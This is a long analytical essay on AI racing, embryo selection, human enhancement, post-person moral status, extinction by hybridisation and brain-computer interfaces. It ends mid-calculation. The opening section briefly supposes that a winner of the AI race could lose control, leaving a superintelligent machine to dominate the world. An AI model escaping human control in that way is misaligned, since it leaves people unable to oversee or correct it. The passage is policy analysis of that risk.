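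Several industry leaders seem to see the problem similarly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

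A company gives up little by promising to slow down if others do, and critics reasonably warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. But a company that feared both the danger and losing the race would ask for a rule that slowed everyone, so its support for one doesn't show that it is insincere.

The US government has refused to slow development. In the same month, Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. This counts against Roussel and colleagues' argument that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. They cite Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as evidence, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

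On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and does not limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The accord could still reduce the danger. In his model, if every laboratory raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would race faster in response.

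### The case for racing

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on Less Wrong, summarises the usual defence of racing as "if we don't build it, then they will", then disputes it. "They" usually means China, though it can mean another company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, and he fears what an authoritarian government would do with it. He also thinks a comfortable American lead would make the technology safer, because the leader could use some of the extra time for precautions, while nobody would have time to spare in a close race.

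The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports his point about the lead, at least when teams know each other's capabilities. An American pause that China ignored could therefore be dangerous, because it would turn a comfortable lead into a close race.

But the argument works only if the leader slows down when it has time to, and a government that refuses in advance to restrain its companies makes this less likely. A country's lead over its rivals also doesn't stop its own companies from racing each other. If OpenAI is years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only weeks ahead of Anthropic, it still has reason to hurry. Racing with China cannot solve that problem, but a law that applied to all American companies might.

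Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win such a race, and it might not be the United States. They also note that if the winner loses control, the machine may dominate the world, and it would hardly matter who had built it. The case for racing is therefore strongest for people who think that control will be fairly easy and that a Chinese victory would be terrible, and much weaker for people who think control will be hard.

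Katzke and Futerman argue that a race could also undermine the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner wants it to protect. A government able to dominate every foreign rival might be just as hard for its own citizens to restrain.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the contest Aschenbrenner describes exists. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argued that there is little evidence that China is sprinting to superintelligence, and that Americans who talk as if it were may cause it to start. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing.

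Rendall and colleagues largely agree with him. Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. A country that wants AI in its factories and hospitals is still competing with the United States, but it has less reason to skip safety work to be first.

Those who believe there is a race can point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues take this example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban. One company's plans don't prove what a government intends. But the Chinese government could change its mind quickly if it saw superintelligence coming, and companies like Alibaba would give it a good starting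 position. The government might also keep such a decision secret, so a lack of public evidence is only partly reassuring.

The race between American companies is much harder to deny. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, the US government could slow these companies down by law without losing much strategically. Without such a law, each company would still have to worry about its American competitors.

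## Would enhanced people dominate or destroy the unenhanced?

If genetic enhancement produced people so able that everyone else felt threatened, neighbours might come to fear each other. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, thought such a division could end in genocide. They reasoned that anyone able to clone people would soon try to improve the copies. If this worked, a new species or subspecies would emerge, and its members would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first.

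To prevent this, Annas and colleagues, who specialise in health law, drafted a treaty called the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Governments that joined would ban starting a pregnancy with a clone or with an embryo carrying deliberate heritable changes. People who want to alter the species would then have to persuade the world that it was safe. But the draft covers much more than superhumans. Doctors would break the treaty if they replaced the mutation that causes Huntington's disease with the version of the gene most people carry, even though the child would not belong to a new species in any sense.

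The biologist Lee Silver's *Remaking Eden* (1997) described a slower division, in which enhanced people dominate the unenhanced without having to kill them. He thought that parents who pay for early education would also pay for genetic advantages, and that nobody could stop the market. In his scenario for the year 2350, a tenth of Americans are "GenRich" and run the economy, while the "naturals" do badly paid work. The two classes intermarry less and less, and eventually become separate species.

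In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy depends on the belief that all humans share some essential quality, which he called Factor X, and therefore have equal dignity. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1826 that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama worried about what would happen to the principle of equal dignity, which makes such domination wrong, if biotechnology could breed some people with saddles and others with boots and spurs.

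Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied to both arguments. He expects people with different enhancements to form a continuum that overlaps with the unenhanced, rather than a separate species. Societies already contain people of very different strength, health and intelligence, and their laws protect the weak. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle join forces and kill the shortest 10%, but they don't. He answered Fukuyama by arguing that some people can gain moral recognition without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property.

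The example of height is weaker than it looks, because tall people don't think of themselves as a group. Killers in past genocides usually chose their victims by ethnicity, religion or politics, and an enhanced elite with its own schools and clinics might be more like an ethnic, religious or political group than like the tall. Moral progress can also be reversed. German Jews lost their citizenship in 1935, and many black Americans lost the vote in the late nineteenth century. Bostrom is right that present differences in ability do not lead to massacres, but much larger differences might if the enhanced formed a closed group, the two sides became hostile, and one of them had the power to act.

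### How large a gap could embryo selection create?

Several companies help parents choose among embryos, though none can yet edit an embryo's DNA to make a cleverer child. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory, often produces several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

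The average benefit, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × √(r²/2) × σ.

Here n is the number of embryos, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ. The share of people's differences in the trait that the score accounts for is r². The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The expected maximum is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. With an r² of 0.05, the gain is

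1.54 × √(0.05/2) × 15 ≈ 3.7 IQ points.

| Share of differences the score accounts for (r²) | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

The top row is close to the findings of a 2019 study in the journal *Cell*, which estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. The second row uses a figure from Nucleus Genomics, an American startup that released a new score in September 2026. Nucleus advertises a difference of 14 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents without the test would not deliberately pick the worst. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that choosing the best embryo over an average one is worth half as much, about 7 points, which agrees with the formula.

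Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings, and that it tested the score on about 40,000 of them. Comparing siblings is the right method because, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out, scores partly reflect where people live and their social circumstances, and that part is useless for choosing between embryos with the same parents. In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues found that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families considerably better than differences between twins.

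However, the 19% comes from the company's own white paper and includes an upward correction for the unreliability of the test, a short set of reasoning questions from the health study UK Biobank. The correction is legitimate if the company estimated the test's reliability properly, but an independent team would need to check that. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to Freedom Bunker.

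Even a score this good leaves most of the differences between siblings unexplained. If ten embryos would differ as adults as much as ordinary siblings do, the one with the best score would still have about a one in four chance of turning out below their average. In the *Cell* study, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of 28 large families.

Parents will usually gain less than the formula suggests. Clinics typically collect 10 to 20 eggs, and only a few become embryos that are ready to implant, so ten embryos is optimistic. If each embryo has an even chance of leading to a birth, and parents implant the highest-scoring ones first, the average gain falls from 7.1 points to about 5.2. Parents who give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated trait, such as a low risk of heart disease, get only about 71% of the possible gain in each. The scores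 also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans.

Even if every selected child gained 7 points, a randomly chosen unselected child would still score higher than a randomly chosen selected one about 37% of the time. The selected children would be part of the overlapping continuum that Bostrom expects, far from being a new species.

A larger gap would require a different technique. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, the company Conception is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, which could eventually give parents hundreds of embryos. But selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only roughly doubles the gain, because extreme scores are rare. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered turning cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, making new embryos from those, and selecting again. They estimated that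 ten rounds would raise IQ by at most about 130 points.

That would be a posthuman gap, and the process might take years instead of centuries. But it relies on making eggs and sperm from human cells, which nobody can yet do safely. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond any genome that has ever existed. Variants that each help a little in ordinary people might not add up when an embryo carries nearly all of them. IQ tests cannot measure such scores, because nobody has them.

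### Screening and editing in 2025 and 2026

Screening embryos for intelligence is already a small business. Nucleus, Orchid, Genomic Prediction and Herasight all sell polygenic scores for embryos, and Herasight's cover height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). City News Service reports that a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs between $50,000 and $200,000. In 2025 there were perhaps a few hundred screened children worldwide, and the oldest were just over five.

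American law allows clinics to select embryos by polygenic score, but British law does not. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, concluded that clinics should not use this screening yet because it is unproven. The society cannot ban it, and companies have continued to sell it.

Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it can add variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Two newer techniques, base editing and prime editing, are more precise. Most scientists still think it is too early to make babies from edited embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

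Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which describes itself as a research company working only on severe inherited diseases. Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian press report. Preventive's founder says it has no current plans to implant edited embryos.

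Some researchers doubt that preventing disease is these companies' real aim. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that they are in the business of "baby improvement". Tie denies this about her company. Other people are open about their interest in enhancement. In June 2025 about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents met in Berkeley to discuss the future of reproduction, and Undark found clear interest there in engineering smarter and stronger people.

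Scientists cannot yet edit embryos for greater intelligence. Correcting Huntington's disease means changing one gene, but thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Suppose each edit added 0.2 IQ points. A gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and if each had a 99% chance of causing no damage, the chance of an undamaged embryo would be 0.99^250, or about 8%. Researchers would also have to distinguish the variants that cause differences in intelligence from those that merely occur near them in the genome.

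The law is much stricter on editing embryos than on screening them. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in many countries, including Britain. In the United States, Congress has for years prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium, and a group of prominent scientists had proposed a temporary one in 2019, but neither proposal is binding. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she is very concerned about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loose. Annas and colleagues proposed a worldwide treaty for the same reason, which remains a good argument for one even if their prediction of genocide is wrong.

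### Would the enhanced form a closed group?

A small advantage could keep growing over the generations, but only if the people who had it married each other. Suppose selection adds 7 IQ points in every generation and children inherit the gain. If families who select always marry into other such families, their advantage after ten generations is 70 points. If they always marry outsiders, each child inherits on average half of the enhanced parent's advantage and gains another 7 points. The advantage is then 7 points in the first generation, 10.5 in the second and 12.25 in the third, and it never goes above 14.

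So Silver's two classes depend more on marriage than on genetics. Such marriage customs can last without any biological barrier, as in the many Indian castes that have married mostly among themselves for well over a thousand years. But the ten generations in the example would take 250 to 300 years, and few people who pay for an embryo test today can predict whom their great-grandchildren will marry.

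Whether enhanced people could dominate also depends on what enhancement costs. Few people will have it while it is expensive, and those who do won't be an elite for long if it becomes cheap. In 2023 only 2.6% of American births followed IVF, according to Undark. Enhancement would be most divisive if it worked very well and most people couldn't get it for generations. Annas and colleagues thought this likely, since fewer than a tenth of the world's population had access to modern medicine when they wrote. But prices have fallen for many medical technologies, and a government worried about society splitting into two classes could pay for everyone's treatment, as some already do for IVF.

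A separate biological species is even further away. People with a few hundred altered variants could still have children with everyone else, because those variants are already scattered through the population. An engineer could create a barrier faster by adding or rearranging chromosomes, so that mixed couples had few healthy children. Parents would have little reason to want this, since it would leave their children with far fewer possible partners.

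### Hostility and the power to act on it

Annas and colleagues assert, without argument, that posthumans would despise ordinary humans. The first enhanced people will have unenhanced parents, grandparents and teachers, and it is hard to see why they would want to enslave these people. But people of equal natural ability have enslaved and slaughtered each other throughout history. European colonists held power through weapons, ships and wealth, and many then persuaded themselves that the people they ruled were naturally inferior. A real difference in ability would make such a belief easier to defend.

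The opposite danger, that ordinary people attack the enhanced first, also has a precedent. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, after propaganda portrayed the Tutsi as an alien elite who meant to rule the Hutu again. A widespread belief in a threat was enough, without any real difference in ability. In the early decades, enhanced people would be few, young and easy to find in clinic records, so they would be in more danger than the unenhanced. The draft treaty's preamble warns that altered people might lose their human rights, but calling them a new species could make it easier to deny them those rights.

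Fear of a future shift in power can cause a preventive war, but mainly when the shift is fast. Genetic enhancement would shift power very slowly. Unenhanced people would control every army and parliament for decades, and they could ban enhancement, tax it or make it free long before anyone had to choose between killing and submitting.

A few extra IQ points would also give the enhanced little power. The sociologist Tarmo Strenze reviewed many long-term studies in 2007 and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between intelligence and later income. At that correlation, 7 extra points would raise a person's expected income by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A family that can spend $100,000 on choosing an embryo probably gives its children a bigger advantage through schools, connections and inheritance. A mild version of Silver's prediction is therefore quite plausible, in which embryo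 selection helps an existing upper class to justify itself, as titles and expensive schools have done, without making its members much more capable.

### Would posthumans have a higher moral status?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks ordinary people would be in danger even if posthumans were perfectly just. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), he argues that sufficiently enhanced beings would probably be "post-persons", whose interests count for more than a person's. Post-persons might then be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people, much as many of us think scientists are entitled to experiment on monkeys.

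Agar was replying to Allen Buchanan, who had doubted in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A being qualifies if it can reason about what to do and hold others accountable, and reasoning better does not raise its status. This fits the common belief that a brilliant person and a slow one have the same rights.

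Agar accepts that differences within the present human range don't affect moral status, but thinks much larger ones might. He compares moral status to classes at a language school, where students with somewhat different skills share an intermediate class but there is still an advanced class above it. He admits that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the higher moral class, but he would expect this, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. As evidence that a higher class exists, he points to the three levels we already recognise, which are those of rocks (which count for nothing), sentient animals and persons. Since reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks there are probably more levels above these.

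Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The step from a rock to a sheep is also special because a sheep can suffer and a rock can't, and it isn't obvious that any increase in intelligence would make a comparable difference. Some philosophers reject levels of moral status altogether and hold that equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it.

Agar's argument about sacrifice depends on why it is wrong to kill one person to benefit others. Most people would allow the sacrifice of a few workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town, but not lethal experiments on a few people to find a cure. Agar offers two explanations for why persons are protected from such experiments: they can reason, or they are the highest beings around. Persons would keep the protection under the first explanation whatever else existed, but would lose it under the second once post-persons arrived.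 He prefers the second, because people already sacrifice carrots for rabbits and monkeys for human patients.

Under the second explanation, the arrival of superior aliens could make previously wrong experiments on people permissible, although nothing about the victims had changed. This strange consequence makes the first explanation more attractive. Many people who object to experiments on monkeys would also conclude from Agar's comparison that humans have treated monkeys badly, not that posthumans would be permitted to treat humans the same way.

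Other philosophers accept that post-persons are possible but reject Agar's conclusion that creating them would be wrong. The title of Douglas (2012), *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, states his main objection. Agar had tried to rule out compensation on the grounds that monkeys used in Parkinson's research are not first in line for the treatment. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that he counts ordinary people's losses in a way that favours them, because if post-persons mattered more, their gains should matter more too. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that enhancement could lower a being's moral status, because people who could control their own mental states would be less vulnerable and so might have a weaker claim to protection.

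Even if Buchanan is right, posthumans who were convinced by Agar's argument could do terrible things with a clear conscience. This is a good reason to be cautious about creating beings far beyond the human range. But the concern doesn't apply to a child who scores a few points higher on an IQ test, since Agar agrees that such differences don't change moral status.

### Human generations and the pace of AI

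Embryo selection is far slower than AI progress, though Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, compared the two when he announced the company's new score, as Freedom Bunker reports: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." A child conceived in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by that same year. By then, embryo selection could at best have produced one adult generation with an average advantage of a few IQ points.

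AI developers can train a model, find its faults and release a better one within months, and copy it onto thousands of machines. Geneticists have to wait about two decades to learn whether a change to an embryo produced a more capable adult, and another generation before they can build on the result.

Better AI might also speed up genetics. Origin is already testing gene editors designed with the help of AI, according to NPR, and a much more capable system might find out which variants affect intelligence and how to change hundreds of them safely. But children born with those changes would take years to grow up, and by then an AI able to design the changes would probably be far more capable than they were. A genetic elite would have time to become dangerous mainly if AI progress stalled, or if governments held it back for several generations.

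## Could humanity end through hybridisation?

Enhanced people might end the unenhanced without harming any of them, by having children with them. Many animals and plants are disappearing in this way, often because of human activity. *Extinction by Hybridization and Introgression* (Rhymer and Simberloff, 1996) describes how people cause this by releasing foreign species or by changing habitats so that species that used to live apart come into contact. Introgression is the passage of genes from one population into another through hybrids that breed with it. Rhymer and Simberloff thought the problem was worst for rare species that meet common ones, but they also regarded some exchange of genes as a normal and constructive part of evolution.

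### How interbreeding removes a population

Interbreeding can wipe out a population in two ways, which *Hybridization and extinction* (Todesco, Pascual and colleagues, 2016) calls demographic and genetic swamping. In demographic swamping, the hybrids are sterile or sickly, so parents that mate with the other population waste their breeding effort. If this happens often enough, the population dies out. *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation* gives the example of Fowler's toad, which has declined partly because its matings with the Gulf Coast toad produce few viable offspring.

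In genetic swamping, the hybrids are healthy and fertile. Each generation contains fewer individuals without mixed ancestry, until none remain, but the lost population's genes survive in the hybrids. European roe deer introduced to Italy have swamped the native subspecies this way, according to *Consequences of Hybridization in Mammals*. The process can't reverse itself, because two hybrids cannot have a purebred descendant.

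Todesco and colleagues surveyed 143 cases of hybridisation and judged that it threatened a population in 69 of them. Genetic swamping was the cause in 87% of those 69. Hybridisation was a threat in 72% of the cases where people had played a part, and in 46% of the cases where they had not. The researchers had searched for papers containing the word "extinction", so they probably overestimated how often hybridisation is dangerous, and they admit that none of their comparisons would pass the strictest statistical test. Even so, the predominance of genetic swamping is large enough to be believable.

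Demographic swamping would mostly threaten the enhanced. Suppose that 1% of people were so heavily altered that they could not have healthy children with unenhanced people. If people chose partners at random, 99% of enhanced people would be in couples unable to have healthy children, compared with 1% of unenhanced people. In practice, enhanced people would learn the cause and look for each other. Either way, the unenhanced would survive demographic swamping, so only genetic swamping could plausibly eliminate them.

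### What happened to the Neanderthals

Modern humans have already absorbed part of another human population. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread there from Africa. Geneticists published a draft of the Neanderthal genome in 2010 and estimated that 1% to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals. *Neandertal Demise* reports a later estimate of 1.5% to 2.1%, based on a better genome sequence.

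Different people carry different pieces of Neanderthal DNA. In 2014 Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey combined segments from 665 living Europeans and East Asians and recovered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome. Neanderthals are extinct, but a good part of what made them different still functions in living people, possibly including some genes that help fight infections.

It is less certain that interbreeding is why the Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that it could have been. In the model, a few modern humans at a time join small Neanderthal groups, and neither kind of human has any advantage over the other. Neanderthals numbered only a few thousand, and the newcomers came from a population at least ten times larger, so they could keep arriving. Under these conditions, modern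 human genes replace almost all the Neanderthals' genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If a share m of the parents in each generation are newcomers, the share of Neanderthal ancestry left after t generations is

(1 − m)^t.

If a generation lasts 25 years, 10,000 years is 400 generations. One newcomer among every hundred parents would be enough to reduce Neanderthal ancestry to about 2% in that time. Over 30,000 years, one in three hundred would have the same effect.

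Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may have contributed, including inbreeding, climate change, new diseases and competition for food. There is also genetic evidence against their explanation. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues published the genomes of five late Neanderthals and found no sign of recent modern human ancestors in any of them. Five individuals can't represent every group, and there is good evidence of much older mixing, from 200,000 years ago or more. But if modern humans had been diluting the last Neanderthal populations for thousands of years, at least one of the five genomes would probably show it. The DNA of living people therefore proves that the two populations interbred, but not that this caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

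### Ten generations of mixing

Suppose that 1% of people today carry an altered stretch of DNA because somebody edited it when they were embryos. Call a person unmixed if neither they nor any of their ancestors carried the alteration. A child is unmixed only if both parents are. If people choose partners at random, the unmixed share of each generation is therefore the square of the share before it, and after t generations it is

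0.99^(2^t).

| Generation | Unmixed people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 7 | 28% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.003% |

In a population of 8 billion, about 270,000 unmixed people would be left after ten generations, about nine after eleven, and none after twelve, or some 300 years. Nobody would have died early or gone without children, and hardly anyone would have noticed a change during the first century.

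The average share of altered ancestry, meanwhile, has stayed at 1%. Each child's share is the average of its parents' shares, so mixing spreads altered ancestry without raising the average. A person's family tree has 1,024 places ten generations back, and on average about ten of them belong to carriers. Most people wouldn't have inherited the altered stretch itself. If each original carrier had one copy, about half of their children received it, and the proportion of people who carry it stays close to 1%.

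So the number of unenhanced people left depends almost entirely on who counts as one:

| What makes someone unenhanced | Share of people after ten generations |
|---|---|
| No ancestor carried the alteration | 0.003% |
| They do not carry the alteration themselves | 99% |
| Most of their ancestry is unaltered | Practically 100% |

Under the strictest definition, purely enhanced people would also disappear, and much sooner. If a purely enhanced person is someone whose first-generation ancestors were all carriers, their share would fall from 1% to 0.01% in one generation and to one person in 100 million in the next, and there would be none by the third.

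Family trees have always mixed like this. In 2004 Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Joseph Chang simulated human ancestry with fairly cautious assumptions about migration and concluded that a person who lived several thousand years ago was probably an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one. If having one ancestor with an unusual gene made someone a different kind of human, there would have been no ordinary humans for thousands of years.

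People don't choose partners at random, but this mostly slows the decline in the unmixed share. If nine tenths of unmixed people insist on an unmixed partner and the rest don't care, the share takes about 57 generations, or roughly 1,500 years, to fall to 28%, instead of the seven generations it takes with random choice. The decline would stop only if the two groups avoided each other completely, as in Lee Silver's prediction of two separate classes.

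### If the alteration affects survival

Natural selection could make the altered segment, as well as the ancestry, common. Suppose each altered copy raises the expected number of surviving children by 10%, and half a per cent of all copies of that stretch of DNA are altered at the start. The ratio of altered to unaltered copies then grows by 10% each generation, so half the copies are altered after 56 generations and 99% after 104. By then, almost 3,000 years from now, only about one person in 10,000 would lack the alteration.

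Only the advantageous segment and the DNA close to it would spread, not the rest of the original carriers' DNA, because parents shuffle their genes when they make eggs and sperm. Most Tibetans, for example, have a gene variant inherited from the Denisovans, an extinct human population, that helps them live at high altitude. Yet far less than 1% of Tibetans' DNA is Denisovan, and nobody considers them less human because of it.

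An advantage of 10% is also very large by human standards. Most estimates are lower for the variant that lets adults digest milk, which is one of the clearest cases of recent selection. An alteration that raises intelligence might have no such advantage, since better-educated people in many rich countries have fewer children. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that genetic variants linked to longer education had become slightly rarer in Iceland over the twentieth century.

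In *Simulating the extinction of parental lineages from introgressive hybridization*, Epifanio and Philipp varied the fitness of hybrids and how strongly animals preferred their own kind. They found that pure lineages tended to disappear even when hybrids were at a heavy disadvantage. In the human example, a harmful alteration could die out after everybody had acquired an ancestor who carried it. Under the strict definition, unenhanced humans would then be extinct even though nobody still had the alteration.

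The strict definition would be much more meaningful if the alteration were a gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome so that nearly all of a carrier's children inherit it. With a perfect gene drive, everyone descended from a carrier would be a carrier, and the first table above would show how many people lacked the alteration itself. Scientists have built gene drives in laboratory mosquitoes, which breed within weeks. In humans a drive would take centuries to spread, leaving people plenty of time to notice it and edit it out. Parents who wanted the alteration could spread it far more quickly by having every embryo edited, but that wouldn't require any mixing.

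The genetic alterations most likely to turn people into something else are also the least able to spread by interbreeding. Todesco and colleagues describe a model in which two partly compatible plant species merge if they interbreed easily, but coexist if strong barriers keep them from interbreeding. Small alterations would spread easily but leave people recognisably human. A being whose genome differed enough to make it plainly not human probably could not have healthy children with humans.

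### Why implants are different

Children do not inherit implants such as brain electrodes, so each generation would have to choose the surgery again. If 99% of a population of 8 billion chose it, 80 million people would remain unenhanced. Marriages between the two groups wouldn't reduce that number. Unenhanced humans could disappear through implants only if practically everybody accepted one, or if machines replaced human brains entirely and no more children were born.

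The definition of unenhanced humans also causes trouble here, because read literally it excludes anyone with a machine addition to the brain. Well over 100,000 people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions have had electrodes implanted in their brains to control their symptoms. The definition excludes them even though their implants restore a lost ability rather than add a new one.

Some writers use "merging" even more loosely. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that students who rely on chatbots to think for them are already combining AI with their own minds, and that losing access might feel like a reversible brain injury. Torres also includes the 72% of American teenagers who, in one study, used AI for companionship. Such dependence may well be harmful, but unlike biological hybridisation, it would be reversible. A student who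 cannot write an essay without help can still learn to, and the student's children will be born with ordinary brains.

### What brain–computer interfaces can do

A brain–computer interface records the activity of nerve cells and turns it into commands for a machine. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. Its device picks up signals from the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, software uses those signals to move a cursor.

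Neuralink implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. By 28 January 2026 it had 21 participants worldwide, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's own announcements. Its trials are open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and no regulator has approved the device for general use.

An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second. Neuralink says that several participants have reached this range, and that one exceeded 10 bits a second in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with each movement assigned to a letter. After Arbaugh's surgery, some of the threads pulled out of his brain. The company says it then made changes that gave 18 of the next 20 participants a better signal, and that the device has caused no serious harm.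 All these figures come from Neuralink, which has a strong incentive to choose favourable ones.

In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese business report, says this shows that the idea works, but that the company has yet to provide full clinical evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness. Other researchers have made faster progress with speech. In 2023 two Californian teams reported turning the attempted speech of paralysed women into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

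Today's implants transmit a tenth of the 100 bits a second that Vinge had in mind, which is already enough to be valuable to paralysed users. But they give a healthy person nothing that a mouse and keyboard don't, and they don't improve anyone's memory or reasoning.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports that Musk announced Neuralink would begin high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026. Even if that number doubled every year, it would not reach 8 billion until about 2054.

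### The case for merging

Several leaders of the AI industry see merging with machines as a defence against them. They reason that if superintelligence is coming anyway, people who remain as they are will lose control of the world to something much cleverer. In their view, people who become part of that intelligence will keep a say in what it does and face no separate machine with interests opposed to theirs.

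Sam Altman of OpenAI made this argument in a 2017 blog post that Torres quotes. He wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out how to merge with it successfully. He expected the mildest form of merging to be close friendship with a chatbot, and the most extreme to be copying brains into computers. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to improve people rather than entities to replace them. Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain–computer interfaces, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

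Musk says people with smartphones are already cyborgs of a sort, limited by how slowly they can type with their thumbs. He argues that a faster link would let people communicate their wishes quickly enough to keep up with AI. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine account based on eight years of visits to Neuralink, presents Arbaugh as a possible first step towards the union of humans and machines that Musk expects.

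Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and that the artificial part will eventually do nearly all the thinking. He regards this as a continuation of what humans have always done with tools. Torres quotes him as saying that those who refuse "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

Torres replies that billionaires would keep the technology for themselves and leave everyone else behind. That is an assertion about their motives, and companies usually make more money by selling a product widely. But Torres does identify a gap in the argument, since a merger protects only those who take part. The unenhanced would share the world with superintelligent machines and the people who had merged with them.

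### Would the human part keep up?

A human brain may simply be too slow to be a useful partner. Suppose that a combined mind leaves a share h of its work to the biological brain, and that the machine does the rest S times faster than a brain could. The combination is then faster than an unaided person by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/S).

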